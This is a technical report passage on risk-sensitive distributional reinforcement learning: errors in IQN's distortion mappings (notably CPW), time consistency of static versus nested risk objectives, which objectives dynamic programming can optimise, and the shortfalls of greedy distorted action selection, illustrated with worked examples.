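Dabney and colleagues define IQN's objective with a sampling map β, as E[F⁻¹(β(τ))], and state that this equals ∫F⁻¹(τ) dβ(τ). The integral should have dg(τ) instead of dβ(τ), where g is the inverse of β. In general, the integral as they wrote it equals the expectation only for the risk-neutral agent.

CVaR shows the mismatch most clearly. The sampling definition with β(τ) = ατ is correct, but dβ(τ) = α dτ, so the integral is just α times the mean. For the even gamble between −100 and 200 at α = 0.5, the sampling definition gives −100 and the integral gives 25. An agent that maximised the integral would be risk-neutral, because multiplying every action's value by α leaves their order unchanged. The paper also describes concave functions as risk-averse and convex ones as risk-seeking. This is true of g, but the paper's risk-averse Wang and power formulas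 are convex sampling maps.

The slip does no harm to the agent for three of the four families, because the CVaR, Wang and power formulas are sampling maps and the algorithm samples. The CPW formula is a weighting function, so it should be used as g, but the paper uses it as β without inverting it. With c = 0.71, using CPW as g gives the worst 5% of outcomes a weight of 0.106, about twice their probability. Using it as a sampling map sends τ = 0.05 to level 0.106, so the agent draws levels below 0.106 only 5% of the time. The worst 5% of outcomes then get a weight of just 0.016, and the best 5% get 0.010.

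An agent meant to imitate people's overweighting of rare events thus gives them almost no weight. Dabney and colleagues observe that CPW reduces the impact of the tails in their agent, which is true of the sampler but the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. Their finding that the CPW agent scored almost the same as the risk-neutral one on Atari is therefore not evidence about human-like weighting.

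Accidentally inverting CPW is also hard to notice from the agent's behaviour. For the action with outcomes −100, 10 and 60, it changes the value only from 5.2 to 8.8. Inverting Wang changes the value of the same action from −13.2 to 20.0, and someone would probably notice that an agent meant to be cautious was pursuing windfalls.

Later work has repeated it. *Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the CPW formula next to ατ for CVaR as ways to remap quantile levels, and repeats the remark about concavity. The *beta function* module in the open-source library DI-engine stores the uninverted CPW formula in the same lookup table as CVaR, which it computes as the level times α. A user who switches between the two gets a correct agent with CVaR but an inverted one with CPW.

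Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by using g throughout, so their CPW has the intended meaning. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) correctly labels IQN's maps as inverses of the distortion function, but prints the Wang formula under the name CPW. Rawat uses β for a third object, the probability density h′(1 − τ) from which to draw quantile levels, where h corresponds to r in this report. This is a correct density but cannot serve as a sampling map. For the squared risk function, it equals 2 at τ = 0, but quantile levels cannot exceed 1.

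Costs cause a related mix-up because their bad tail is the upper one. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore draws levels between α and 1, so α = 0.9 there means the worst tenth. Queeney and Benosman define their measure for costs and convert it to rewards as −ρ(−Z). *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) mixes the two conventions. Its general formula, combined with its distortion function for CVaR, averages the highest outcomes, while its direct definition of CVaR averages the lowest. For the even gamble between −100 and 200 at α = 0.5, the first gives 200 and the second −100.

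### A test for any implementation

A gamble that loses 100 with probability p and otherwise pays 0 has the value −100 × g(p). Computing this value for a range of p traces out the function that the code really applies. At p = 0.05, the common errors give these results:

| Function | Correct | g used as the sampling map | g counted from the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level 0.47 | −10.6 | −2.4 | 0 |
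| Worst of three | −14.3 | −1.7 | −0.01 |
| Wang, η = −0.85 | −21.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| CPW, c = 0.71 | −10.6 | −1.6 | −13.9 |

The Wang function is a poor test case because both errors have the same effect on it, and code containing both gives the right answer. The same code would fail with another family of distortion functions.

The code should also value a sure return of 100 at exactly 100. IQN's integral fails this check for CVaR, since it gives 100α. A common shortcut for fixed quantiles, which *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* (2021) uses, also fails. It multiplies the width of each interval of levels by the slope of g at a point inside it. With ten equal intervals, slopes taken at the midpoints and a Wang parameter of 0.8 in the cautious direction, the weights add up to 0.95, and the worst tenth gets 0.27 instead of 0.32. Weighting each quantile by the increase in g across its interval,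 g(i/N) − g((i − 1)/N), fixes both problems. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) does this for m ranked successor states, giving the worst a weight of g(1/m).

Both checks should use the gamble's exact quantile function instead of a trained network, and a fine, evenly spaced grid of τ instead of random draws. IQN averages 32 random levels when it chooses an action. For CPW, an estimate of the correct value, −10.6, would then have a standard error of about 5.4, which is too large to distinguish it reliably from the inverted value, −1.6.

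## Time consistency and the objectives dynamic programming can optimise

Two agents that distort the same return with the same function g can behave differently if one applies g once to the whole episode and the other applies it at every step. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which works backwards through an episode, finding the best actions in the last states first and treating those choices as fixed when it deals with earlier states. For most distorted expectations of the whole return, this procedure can choose the wrong actions.

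### Static and nested objectives

A static objective applies the risk measure ρ once, from the start:

maximise ρ(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …) over all policies

A policy can take account of everything that has happened so far. An agent that maximises the mean gains nothing from this memory, but an agent that maximises CVaR can, since it may be able to take more risk after a good start.

A nested objective applies ρ at every step, to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows:

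V(s) = max over a of ρ(R + γV(S′))

The risk measure ρ acts on the distribution of the reward R and next state S′ that follow from action a in state s. For a fixed policy, the nested value is ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …))), where each inner ρ is conditional on what the agent will know by then. If ρ is the mean, the static and nested values are equal, because an average of averages, each weighted by its probability, is the overall average. If ρ is CVaR, the two values usually differ.

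### A plan that the agent later abandons

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, give a small example in which a static objective's ranking of the choices changes halfway through the episode. The episode begins with a coin flip. Heads gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Tails gives no reward and leads to a second state, where the agent can take a certain reward of 0.01 or flip another coin for a reward of 1 or 0. There is no discounting, and the agent maximises CVaR at level 0.4.

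| Choice in the second state | CVaR judged from the start | CVaR judged in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.375 | 0 |
| Take the sure 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Measured from the start state, a policy of always gambling returns 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise. The worst 40% of episodes are the 25% that return 0 and another 15% that return 1, so their average is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. If the agent takes the sure 0.01 instead, half of all episodes return 0.01, so the worst 40% average 0.01. But measured from the second state, the gamble returns 0 half the time, so its worst 40% of outcomes average 0, which is less than the sure 0.01.

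The agent knew at the start that it would reach the second state half the time and allowed for this, so the ranking changes only because it resets the level there. The worst 40% of all episodes can all pass through the second state, where they make up 80% of the episodes. An agent following its original plan would therefore judge the gamble by its worst 80% of outcomes, which average 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Resetting the level to 40% makes the agent far more cautious than it had planned to be.

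Time consistency rules out such reversals. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) gives several equivalent definitions. Under one of them, if X is at least as good as Y in every situation that could arise at the next step, then X is at least as good as Y now. The coin example violates this condition because gambling is better from the start, even though the two policies are equally good after heads and the sure 0.01 is better after tails.

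The behaviour of an agent with such preferences depends on how it treats its own future choices. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, a 2017 paper on when to stop a random process, distinguishes three types of agent under distorted probabilities.

- A naive agent works out the best plan afresh at each step and follows it for that step only. In the example it expects to gamble, changes its mind after tails, and ends up with a policy whose CVaR from the start is 0.01.
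- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. As *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) describes it, this agent looks for an equilibrium among its present and future selves. Here it also gets 0.01, because its only choice comes after tails.
- A resolute agent, which this literature usually calls "pre-committed", solves the problem once at the start and keeps to the plan. It gambles and gets 0.375.

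The naive and sophisticated agents choose differently if both can take a sure 0.3 instead of playing. The naive agent declines it because it expects 0.375, but ends up with 0.01. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 0.3. It would also give up as much as 0.075 at the start to have the sure 0.01 removed from the second state, because it could then play for 0.375. Whether a rational agent should keep to its plan is left to the comparison with normative theories.

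Training can remove the naive agent's errors. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) presents an algorithm that turns naive strategies into sophisticated ones in at most T − 1 rounds of training, where T is the number of periods. The agent doesn't become resolute, however. In the coin example, it would learn to expect 0.01 but would still get the same amount.

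### What nesting gains

Nested objectives are time-consistent by construction and have a Bellman equation. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, derives the equation from the three coherence conditions that every distorted expectation meets. These conditions ensure that past rewards and the discount do not affect later comparisons, and that improving the continuation in one state cannot make an earlier state worse. The agent can therefore optimise each state separately. The derivation also requires that the agent cannot gain by choosing at random between actions, which holds for every concave g.

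When γ is below 1, the nested equation for CVaR behaves much like the ordinary Bellman equation. Lim and Malik note that each application shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, and that some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary, so it always takes the same action in the same state. *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes* (Cheng and Jaimungal, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of nested measures, policies that depend on earlier events do no better than policies that depend only on the current state. These measures can also vary from state to state, so a designer could make a car more cautious near a school than on an empty road.

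Nesting is also nearly the only way to get time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) cites Ruszczyński's earlier theorem that a risk measure on whole cost sequences must have the nested form if it is time-consistent and meets a few basic conditions, such as never preferring higher costs. Such a measure is called a Markov risk measure if, under a policy that looks only at the current state, the value it assigns to future costs also depends only on that state.

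### What nesting costs

In the coin example, the nested agent takes the sure 0.01, and it is consistent because it already prefers this to the gamble at the start. It values the second coin flip at 0, so it also values an even chance of 0 or 1 at 0. Always gambling therefore has a nested CVaR of 0, although it pays 1 in three quarters of episodes and has a static CVaR of 0.375.

This pessimism accumulates over long episodes. If an episode has 100 independent, normally distributed rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 10. Under the Wang transform with η = −0.85, the static value is therefore 8.5 below the mean. The nested objective subtracts 0.85 at every step, so its value is 85 below the mean. The probability of a total that low is about 10⁻¹⁷. Weakening η to −0.085 would match the static value, but the nested agent would then be almost risk-neutral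 in an episode where all the risk falls in a single step, so no single η gives it the same risk aversion towards the total in both cases.

The same compounding appears in learning guarantees. One measure that Ruszczyński and Zhang study is the expected worst of N draws, applied at each step. Their bound on the algorithm's total loss during learning contains the factor N^(H−1), where H is the number of steps. With N = 2, this factor is 2 for two steps and 512 for ten. This is probably because the worst of two draws can double the weight of a bad transition, so a run of nine bad transitions can get 512 times its true probability. The bound is only an upper limit, but it suggests that nested objectives may need much more data when episodes are long.

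Nested CVaR is sometimes higher than static CVaR. Suppose that 40% of episodes lead to a sure return of 1, and the other 60% lead to a gamble that returns 0 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise. At level 0.4, the gamble has a CVaR of 3.75, so the nested measure counts the sure return as the worst 40% of cases and gives a total value of 1. But 15% of all episodes return 0, so the static CVaR is 0.625. The nested measure leaves out these zero returns because they belong to a gamble whose CVaR is higher than the sure return.

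Lim and Malik call the nested version of CVaR hard to interpret, and Delage lists the same drawback. If the static CVaR at the 40% level is 0.375, the worst 40% of episodes have an average return of 0.375, which a designer can check by running the agent. A nested CVaR doesn't correspond to any fixed share of episodes. Nesting is much better suited to a designer who wants each decision to be justifiable from the agent's situation at the time than to one who cares about the distribution of final outcomes.

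### Which static objectives survive backward induction

Marthe and colleagues tested whether dynamic programming can optimise a static objective if it keeps the whole return distribution, as distributional reinforcement learning does, instead of a single number. They considered the most favourable case, an idealised algorithm that knows the environment and stores every distribution exactly. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state it picks the action whose distribution of remaining return has the highest value under the objective s, and it passes that action's whole distribution back to the step before. A sophisticated agent would plan this way if it judged only the rewards still to come.

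They call s "Bellman optimisable" if the algorithm finds the best policy in every decision process. Their theorem concerns problems without discounting that end after a fixed number of steps. Among continuous objectives, only those that rank returns in the same way as

U_λ(Z) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]

are Bellman optimisable, with the mean as the limiting case λ = 0. "Continuous" means that a small change to the distribution, measured by the Wasserstein distance, changes the value only slightly. Negative λ makes the agent cautious, and U_λ is then the entropic risk measure from the section on random variables, with β = −λ. For a normal return its value is μ + λσ²/2. (The paper prints this formula without the ½.)

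The mean and the exponential utilities already had Bellman equations that do not involve return distributions. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published one for the exponential utility in 1972. So storing whole distributions does not let dynamic programming optimise any additional objectives exactly on the original states.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with two properties that any Bellman optimisable objective must have, and each comes from one part of the Bellman equation.

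The first is independence, which arises because the transition to the next state is random. Suppose s ranks distribution ν₁ at least as high as ν₂, but reverses this ranking when both are mixed with the same third distribution ν₃ in the same proportion. Marthe and colleagues then build a decision process on which the algorithm fails. A random first step leads either to a state where the agent chooses between ν₁ and ν₂, or to a state where it gets ν₃. The algorithm makes this choice before it evaluates the first step, so it picks ν₁ and keeps that choice, although ν₂ would be better from the start. The coin example has this form, with the sure 0.01 as ν₁, the second coin flip as ν₂, and the sure 1 after heads as ν₃.

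The second property, translation, is needed because of the reward. If s ranks ν₁ at least as high as ν₂, it must still do so after both are shifted by the same amount c. Otherwise, the algorithm can choose wrongly in a process that gives reward c before offering the choice, because it doesn't take c into account when choosing.

Independence does most of the work. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that any continuous ranking with this property is the ranking of some expected utility E[f(Z)]. It remains to find out which functions f respect translation. Let φ(h) be the sure return that is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or h. By translation, the two must stay equally good when the agent already has x:

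½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)) for every x

Differentiating with respect to h and setting h and x to 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating a second time and setting h = 0 gives

½f″(x) = φ″(0)f′(x) + ¼f″(x), and so f″(x) = 4φ″(0)f′(x)

The ratio of f″ to f′ is thus the same at every level of wealth. If it is 0, f is a straight line and the agent maximises the mean. Otherwise f is exponential, up to a constant factor and a constant term.

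In economic terms, the agent's aversion to a given gamble must not depend on how much it already has. Under the entropic measure with β = 0.01, an even gamble between −100 and 200 is worth −35.5, which is 85.5 below its mean of 50. If the agent has already earned 500, the total is worth 464.5, which is still 85.5 below its mean of 550.

### Sorting the candidates

Distorted expectations pass the translation test, since adding a sure amount adds the same amount to the value, but they fail independence. Under the squared risk function r(p) = p², for example, an even gamble between −100 and 200 is worth −25, so the agent prefers a sure −20. Mixing each option with an equal chance of 200 turns the gamble into a 75% chance of 200 and a 25% chance of −100, worth −100 + 0.5625 × 300 = 68.75. The sure option becomes an even chance of −20 or 200, worth −20 + 0.25 × 220 = 35. The ranking reverses because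 an outcome's weight under distortion depends on what else could happen.

Expected utilities, by contrast, satisfy independence, but most of them fail translation. With the utility √(z + 100), the same gamble is as good as a sure −25, so an agent prefers a sure 0 to the gamble. If the agent has already earned 500, taking the gamble is as good as ending with a sure 541, which is better than the 500 it would have after taking the sure 0. Backward induction would choose the sure 0 in both cases because it does not take the earlier 500 into account.

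| Static objective | Independence | Translation | Exact dynamic programming without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it is not continuous |
| Other expected utilities | Yes | No | No |
| CVaR, Wang, power and CPW distortions | No | Yes | No |
| Median and other quantiles | No | Yes | No |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | No | Yes | No |
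| Rank-dependent utility with a distorted g | No | Only if U is linear or exponential | No |

The theorem does not cover the worst case or the quantiles, because they are not continuous. Backward induction still finds the policy with the best worst case, but it fails for quantiles because they violate independence. Variance penalties also fail in the coin example, with almost the same numbers as CVaR. The mean minus twice the variance is higher for the sure option in the second state (0.01 against 0), but higher for gambling from the start (0.375 against 0.015).

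An agent with an exponential utility never reverses its preference in this way. In the coin example, an agent with β = 1 gambles and one with β = 100 takes the sure 0.01, and each judges its choice to be best both at the start and after tails. However, exponential utilities offer only a narrow range of risk attitudes, because the designer can set only β, and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling β, whereas an agent with a distorted expectation still ranks its options as before.

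### A parallel result in finance

Financial mathematicians arrived at almost the same list without considering actions at all. Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that time consistency restricts how a risk measure can evaluate a single fixed return as information arrives. Beiglböck and colleagues give a version for as few as two periods. It assumes three things:

- The value at the start depends only on the distribution of the final return.
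- The values at different times are time-consistent.
- A possible loss always counts, however unlikely it is.

If fresh randomness arrives in each period, the measure must then be entropic. On the risk-averse side, the entropic family ranges from the mean to the worst case. These two extremes are its only coherent members, so static CVaR and other spectral measures cannot be time-consistent. The proof does not assume continuity. The degree of risk aversion must also stay constant, since *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) finds that an entropic measure is time-consistent when its coefficient does not change.

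This theorem does not apply to nested measures because they violate its first assumption. A return of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise has a CVaR of 0.375 at level 0.4 if a single draw decides it. If two coin flips in successive steps decide it, as in the policy of always gambling, its nested CVaR is 0. The distribution is the same, but the agent learns the outcome differently. Beiglböck and colleagues regard this sensitivity as reasonable, because early and late resolution are different risks for someone who has to act in the meantime. It is a defect for a designer who cares only about final results.

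### Why discounting breaks the exponential case

Discounting multiplies the return from step t onwards by γᵗ in the total. An agent that applies the entropic measure to the whole discounted return must therefore use the coefficient βγᵗ at step t. It becomes less cautious about the same gamble over time, which is why the agents of Moghimi and colleagues became risk-neutral late in an episode.

Suppose β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, and the agent can choose between a sure 0 and the gamble that yields −100 or 200 with equal probability. At step 0 the gamble is worth −35.5, so the agent takes the sure 0. At step 10 the coefficient has fallen to about 0.0035 and the gamble is worth 12.4, so the agent takes the gamble. The agent first prefers the gamble at step 7. If the same state can occur both early and late, no policy that depends only on the state makes the right choice each time.

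Marthe and colleagues point out that dynamic programming still works if the agent knows the time and changes the coefficient accordingly, but the policy is then no longer stationary. An agent that keeps β fixed in its Bellman equation gets a stationary policy, but it optimises a nested objective rather than the entropic value of its discounted return. The static objective needs only one ranking per state only if that ranking stays the same when returns are multiplied by γ and past reward is added. Among the continuous objectives in the theorem, only the mean meets this condition.

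### Evaluating a fixed policy

Evaluation is easier than optimisation because the policy is fixed. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, asked which statistics of the return distribution an agent can compute exactly by passing only those statistics from state to state. They call a set of statistics "Bellman closed" if their values in one state can be computed from the reward, the discount factor and their values in the next states, using a formula that works for every decision process.

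The mean is Bellman closed by itself. The second moment, E[Z²], becomes closed once the agent also tracks the mean. If m₁ and m₂ are the two moments, then

m₂(s) = E[R² + 2γR·m₁(S′) + γ²m₂(S′)]

The same expansion works for any number of moments. Rowland and colleagues proved that, with discounting, sets of moments are essentially the only finite closed sets of statistics of the form E[h(Z)]. Without discounting, h can also be an exponential function or the product of one with a power of the return.

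Dynamic programming cannot always optimise an objective that it can evaluate. For example, the agent can compute the mean and variance of any fixed policy's return exactly, but backward induction cannot find the policy with the best combination of the two.

CVaR is not even closed. If a sure 0 replaces the second coin flip in the example, the CVaR in the second state remains 0, but the CVaR of the policy from the start falls from 0.375 to 0. The CVaR of the next states therefore does not determine the CVaR of the current state. Quantiles are not closed either. Rowland and colleagues construct two versions of a process that give the agent the same K quantiles in both successor states but different ones in the state before. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that no additional statistics make quantiles closed. The maximum and minimum can be closed, although they are not of the form E[h(Z)].

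Algorithms such as QR-DQN get around the problem by treating their quantiles as the complete distribution, at the price of an approximation error. For discounted problems, Rowland and colleagues prove that the average error of K quantiles is at most

2R_max(5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)²K)

where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. The bound goes to 0 as K grows, but it is very loose. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and 200 quantiles it equals 302, while the whole range of possible returns is only 200 wide. The evidence that quantile methods are accurate in practice comes from experiments.

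How an algorithm fills in the missing information also matters. Expectiles are similar to quantiles but take the size of errors into account, and the ½-expectile is the mean. Rowland and colleagues trained one agent that treated its estimated expectiles as if they were sample returns, and its learned distribution lost its spread as the updates passed along a chain of states. A second agent first constructed a set of returns with the right expectiles and then updated from those, and its learned distribution stayed close to the true one. An agent like the first would badly underestimate risk, even with a well-chosen distortion function.

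### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem of Marthe and colleagues covers policies that dynamic programming finds on the original states, but a designer can add information to the states. An expected-utility agent only has to remember its past reward, because forgetting that reward causes the failure of translation. A CVaR agent also has to carry a target from its original plan. In the coin example, the past reward in the second state is always 0, so remembering it changes nothing. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows that dynamic programming works for CVaR and many other objectives if the state includes a single extra number that combines an initial target with the rewards so far.

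The theorem also requires dynamic programming to succeed in every decision process. In a particular environment, backward induction may still find the best policy for a distorted expectation, for example because the safest action in each state is also part of the safest overall plan. The theorem does not rule out methods that search for a good policy directly, without a Bellman equation for the objective.

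A better approximation of the return distribution does not help. More quantiles bring the estimated CVaR of a given policy closer to its true value, but even with exact distributions, the idealised algorithm in the coin example takes the sure 0.01 and gives up a policy with a CVaR of 0.375.

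## What greedy distorted action selection produces

The usual way to make a distributional agent risk-sensitive is to run this backward procedure on learned distributions. The agent estimates the distribution of remaining return for each action and takes the action with the highest distorted expectation. IQN works this way, and Lim and Malik describe it as the standard strategy for CVaR. In general, this greedy distorted action selection does not maximise the distorted return of the whole episode, although papers often present it as doing so.

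### The operator

Suppose action a in state s gives a reward R and leads to state S′. The agent then updates its estimate in three steps:

1. For each action a′ in S′, it computes ρ_g(Z(S′, a′)), for example by averaging the quantiles at the levels β(τ).
2. It picks the action A* with the highest value.
3. It moves its estimate of Z(s, a) towards the distribution of R + γZ(S′, A*).

Written as an operator on return distributions, this is

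T_g Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, A*), where A* maximises ρ_g(Z(S′, a′)) over a′

and "=" again means that both sides have the same distribution. The distortion affects only the choice of A*. The agent passes back the whole undistorted distribution of the chosen action, whereas a nested objective passes back only its risk-adjusted value. If the estimates converge, they therefore describe the returns that the agent's policy really earns.

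An agent with continuous actions cannot compare every action, so it trains a second network to choose one. In *DSAC*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) train this network on states drawn from past experience to increase the risk measure of the remaining return plus a bonus for varied actions. They apply the risk measure only to the rewards. They present the method as a unified framework for optimising most conventional risk measures, but each state still has its own objective, as it does with discrete actions.

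### Neither the static nor the nested optimum

Lim and Malik used small examples to prove that the greedy operator for CVaR need not reach the static or the nested optimum, even when some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

In one of them, the agent chooses at the start between a sure payoff ε, say 0.01, and a gamble on up to two coin flips. The gamble pays 1 unless both flips come up tails. It involves the same two flips as always gambling in the previous section's coin example, so at level 0.4 it again has a nested value of 0 and a CVaR of 0.375. A nested agent therefore takes the sure 0.01, while the greedy agent, which evaluates the full distribution, gambles.

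Another example reverses the error. The gamble now pays 1 only if the agent wins two rounds in a row. The agent wins each round with probability 0.7, and the CVaR level is 0.5. The second round has a CVaR of 0.4, and the nested value of the whole gamble is (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.16, so a nested agent prefers it to the sure 0.01. But the gamble pays nothing 51% of the time, so its static CVaR is 0 and the greedy agent takes the sure amount.

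The greedy agent finds the static optimum in both cases because all the randomness comes after its only choice. It misses the optimum in the earlier coin example, where it takes the sure 0.01 after tails. All three objectives can also favor different options in a single decision. Suppose an episode starts with a coin flip, and heads pays 10 and ends the episode. After tails, the agent has three options, and the level is again 0.4.

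| Option after tails | Nested value | CVaR of remaining return | CVaR judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 0.3 | **0.3** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two flips, paying 1 unless both are tails | 0 | **0.375** | 0.69 |
| One flip for 10 or 0 | 0 | 0 | **3.75** |

The nested agent takes the sure 0.3, the greedy agent takes the two flips, and the best plan for the whole episode is the single flip for 10. Raising both prizes of 10 to 1,000 would make the best plan worth 375, but the greedy agent would still choose the option worth 0.69, so its loss has no upper limit.

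### Sophisticated choice in finite episodes

When episodes have a fixed maximum length and the state includes the time, the greedy operator performs backward induction. The first sweep over all states settles the last step, and each further sweep settles the step before. The agent then always chooses the action with the highest distorted expectation of the remaining return, given what it will do later.

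Greedy distorted action selection produces the choices of a sophisticated agent. Changing the action at a single state cannot improve the criterion at that state, but changing the actions at several states together can still improve the value from the start.

Zhou and colleagues observed this order of learning in a small grid world. Their IQN agent settled on its final moves first and its opening moves last. It learned to visit squares with a sure reward of 20, although squares that paid 100 three quarters of the time gave a better CVaR over the whole episode. A version with memory of its history found the better route.

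### Ties and cycles

The operator does not always converge. Zhou and colleagues show this with two successive choices between a sure −10 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. At level 0.1, both options have a CVaR of −10 in the second step, so the agent is indifferent between them. But if it gambles in the first step, the CVaR from the start is 79 if it plans to gamble again and −20 if it plans to take the sure −10. If the agent breaks the tie at random on every sweep, its estimate at the start will keep switching between 79 and −20.

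Small changes to the safe option's payoff have equally large effects. If the option pays −11, the agent gambles twice and gets a CVaR of 79. (The paper prints this best value as 7.9, but its probabilities give 79.) Raising the payoff to −5 makes the safe option look better in the second step, so the agent plays safe twice and its CVaR falls to −10. In a trained network, small errors in the estimated quantiles can change which option the agent chooses.

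Zhou and colleagues conclude from the tie that repeatedly applying the operator need not converge to the optimal value unless the risk measure is the mean or a linear function of it. Their proof shows that two sets of estimates with identical CVaRs can have different CVaRs after one update. The operator is therefore not guaranteed to shrink errors, as it does for the mean, where this property ensures convergence. It may still converge without this property. In a finite episode without ties, backward induction always converges, though often to the wrong policy. The theorem is therefore a much stronger result about optimality than about convergence.

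Over an infinite horizon, the operator can cycle even without ties. Suppose an agent can stop for 0 or continue. If it continues, then with probability 0.2 it loses 10 and the game ends. Otherwise it gains 12 and faces the same choice again. Let γ = 0.9 and the level be 0.4.

- If the agent expects to stop next time, continuing returns −10 with probability 0.2 and 12 otherwise. The CVaR is (0.2 × (−10) + 0.2 × 12)/0.4 = 1, so it continues.
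- If it expects to continue next time and then stop, the possible returns are −10, 3 and 22.8, with probabilities 0.2, 0.16 and 0.64. The CVaR is −1.52, so it stops.

Each sweep therefore reverses the choice of the previous one. Neither fixed policy is stable, because an agent that always stops would gain by continuing once, and one that always continues has a CVaR of about −2.3 and would do better to stop. The best plan is to continue exactly once, but an agent that sees only the current state cannot tell whether it has already continued. A network that learns in small steps would probably hover near the point where the two actions look equally good.

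In a finite version of the game, the same alternation makes the agent's first move depend on whether the number of remaining steps is odd or even. The agent continues with one step left, stops with two left and continues with three left.

### How much greedy agents lose in experiments

Lim and Malik's simplest test has three consecutive decisions and a discount factor of 0.9. Each time, the agent chooses between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a steadier one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. By their estimates, always taking the riskier reward is best for the whole episode at CVaR levels above about 0.63, but the greedy agent takes the steadier one in the last step at any level below about 0.83. Between these levels, it is too cautious in the last step because it judges that reward alone. Over three steps, good and bad luck partly cancel, so risk matters less relative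 to the mean.

The rewards are normally distributed, so the loss can be calculated exactly. At level 0.75, greedy backward induction selects the steadier reward at all three steps, which gives a CVaR of 1.90. Always taking the riskier reward gives 2.04, so the greedy policy loses about 7%.

Their more realistic test was deciding when to exercise a stock option. They trained agents on simulated prices fitted to ten large US stocks and tested them on simulated prices and on real prices from 2016 to 2019. An agent that tracked a target for the whole episode had a higher CVaR than the greedy agent across the levels tested, with the largest gaps at low levels.

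Lim and Malik trained agents for CVaR at level 0.25 on the Atari game Asterix. The greedy agent's returns were less spread out than a risk-neutral agent's, but its mean and CVaR were both lower. The test covered three training runs of 30 million steps, and Lim and Malik warn that longer training might change the result.

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, compared greedy agents with agents that optimise the CVaR of the whole episode. In their trading task, an asset's price tends to return to its average. The table gives results averaged over several training runs.

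| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at level 0.5 | CVaR at level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.40 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| Greedy, trained for level 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Whole-episode, trained for level 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| Greedy, trained for level 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Whole-episode, trained for level 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |

At level 0.5, the greedy agent achieved about half the CVaR of the whole-episode agent. The gap of 0.13 is large compared with the standard deviations across runs, which were 0.04 and 0.03. At level 0.2, the greedy agent had a slightly higher CVaR but a much lower mean return. No policy can beat the true whole-episode optimum, so either the difference in CVaR is noise or the whole-episode agent had not found its optimum. Both agents were far more cautious than the risk-neutral one, so greedy selection changes behaviour in the intended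 direction.

Moghimi and Ku also tested the agents on landing a simulated spacecraft in wind, and suggest that the results show the weakness of greedy selection, but the results are little evidence of this. At level 0.5, the greedy agent had a CVaR of −1.3, compared with 4.1 for their own whole-episode agent and −6.3 for an earlier one. The greedy agent's standard deviation across runs was 29, so the results are too noisy to rank the three.

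Despite these results, Rawat says in a 2026 survey that drawing only the lowest quantile levels in IQN yields a CVaR-optimal policy. The survey's inventory experiment does not support this. The resulting policy had an average return of −55.3 over the worst 5% of episodes, compared with −57.5 for the undistorted version. A benchmark policy from exact dynamic programming, which appears to maximise the mean, reached −51.5. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the greedy operator, because Rawat applied the distortion only after training. Part of the gap also probably comes from errors in the network, since the undistorted agent fell well short of the benchmark's mean too.

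### When greedy selection is harmless

Greedy selection maximises the intended objective in one-step problems, such as choosing a single treatment or answering a single prompt, because the remaining return is the whole return. It also does so in longer episodes if all the randomness comes after the agent's last real choice.

Greedy selection also does little harm when g is close to the identity. If g(u) never differs from u by more than d, every distorted expectation differs from the mean by at most d times the range of returns. With H decisions, the greedy policy's value from the start is therefore at most 2(H + 1)dΔ below the best possible, where Δ is the widest range of remaining returns. For two decisions and d = 0.01, this is 6% of Δ. The bound grows with H, so a mild distortion gives less assurance in long episodes.

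A strong distortion is also harmless if one policy is optimal from every state, judged by the remaining return, and there are no ties, because backward induction then finds that policy. This can happen when the same action gives the better return at every quantile level. The condition can fail even when the best policy for the whole episode ignores the past. In the coin example, always gambling is best for the whole episode, but it is not optimal from the second state when judged by the remaining return.

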